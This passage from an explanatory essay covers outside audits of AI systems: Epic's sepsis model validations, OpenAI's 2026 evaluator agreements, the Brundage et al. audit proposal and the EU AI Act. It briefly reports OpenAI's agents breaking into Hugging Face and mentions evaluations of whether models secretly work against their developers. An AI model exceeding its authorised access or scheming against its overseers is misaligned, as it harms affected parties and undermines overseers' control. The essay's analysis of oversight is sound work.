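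Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher from the study says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. The first model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so they may learn little from a warning based on the order.

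Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let hospitals adjust the model using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table compares Epic's AUC figures with those from outside studies. The pooled figure comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

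| Version | Epic's figures | Outside figures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in the 2021 study, 0.65 pooled over three studies, 0.65–0.84 at the four health systems |
| Second | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at the four health systems |

The new model did better than the old one at all four health systems, and this time Epic's figures were close to those from the outside evaluation. The model had a good AUC, but when each health system set the alarm to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

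Following Epic's recommendation, the analysis also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the alarm would have caught about 42% of all cases there. No model could have given much warning for them, but a hospital that expects to catch 60% of its cases needs to know about the exclusion.

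The sepsis model predicts a diagnosis and is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the size of its shortfall is weak evidence about coding agents. The outside audit method is easier to copy. The hospitals had their own patients' records and could define the outcome themselves, so Epic couldn't choose the cases. A software firm can likewise run a coding agent on its own bugs and count the repairs it would merge. It should do this before relying on the agent, because a critical audit may not end the use of a tool already adopted. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first model in August 2025, four years after the critical study.

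### Outside evaluation of frontier models in 2026

Most outside evaluations of frontier models test for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and the developer can distort them through the same four decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms the company had been using. Assessors could test early versions of a model, and some tested versions with fewer safeguards or read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and says that no payment depends on the results.

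The contract excerpts in that document require OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes anything. They also treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing approval.

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, separately promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

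| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
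| Goodfire | models' internal workings during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors can get much more than the finished model, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI still has a large say in what they see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

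Apollo's publication terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

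Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors can apparently talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some research teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The criticism of access seems right, because employees can talk to most colleagues without permission. But the agreements are pilots, and Apollo's right to report what it couldn't examine will help readers judge the results.

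*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for something stronger, defining four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second-lowest for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

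To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could check the work of AI auditors, as the backchecks did for auditors in Gujarat. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

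In the European Union, regulators can evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission do this when it can't tell from the provider's documents whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that refuse access or break the Act's other rules on these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these evaluations concern legal compliance and large-scale risks, so a buyer can't expect them to measure how often a coding agent repairs bugs.

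### Objections to outside audits

Independent audits cost more. The fee in Gujarat nearly doubled, and Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively put the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. For the invented company, 40 reviews and eight backchecks at an hour each would take 48 hours, a little over a week of one engineer's time. An investigation of a frontier developer would take far more time, so it makes sense to match the depth of an audit to the harm a wrong answer could do.

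Audits also take time, and a company that retrains its agent every month may have replaced it before the report appears. The company and auditor can avoid most of the delay by agreeing on the contract, the standard and the reviewers before training ends. Four maintainers could then review ten repairs each in a couple of days. The company can release the agent in the meantime if it labels the success rate as unaudited. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that major changes should trigger a new review.

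Confidentiality is a stronger objection to giving auditors access, since bug reports can contain customers' code and training records can reveal valuable methods. But it justifies restricting what auditors disclose more than what they see. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publish only counts and conclusions.

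Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but these summaries may be unreliable. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reported that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. Auditors who rely on AI summaries should check a random sample of them against the original records.

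Developers usually know their systems better than outsiders do, and outsiders make mistakes. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company testing its models' hacking abilities, misconfigured a test environment meant to be isolated, which gave the models access to the public internet. The developer can help by checking the set-up and correcting factual errors, as long as it doesn't choose the cases or decide the verdicts.

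Judging outcomes also takes different expertise from training a model. Maintainers know whether a repair belongs in their project, and doctors know which definition of sepsis matters to patients. Some experiments, however, need the developer's equipment. For one set of large-scale experiments, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. Such a review can find errors in the reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than an independent measurement because the reviewers depend on the developer's data.

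Finally, audit cases can leak into later training. When the auditor runs the agent on the developer's servers, the developer may keep the bug reports and the agent's answers. The developer also needs details of the failures to fix them. A contract can forbid training on the cases, and some evaluators have used OpenAI's models under terms that prevent OpenAI from keeping their data, but neither measure helps once the auditor has explained the failures. The auditor can therefore release half of the failed cases, retire them from future audits, and keep the other half secret. If the next version does much better on the secret half than on new bugs of similar difficulty, the secret cases have probably leaked, and the auditor should rely only on the new bugs.
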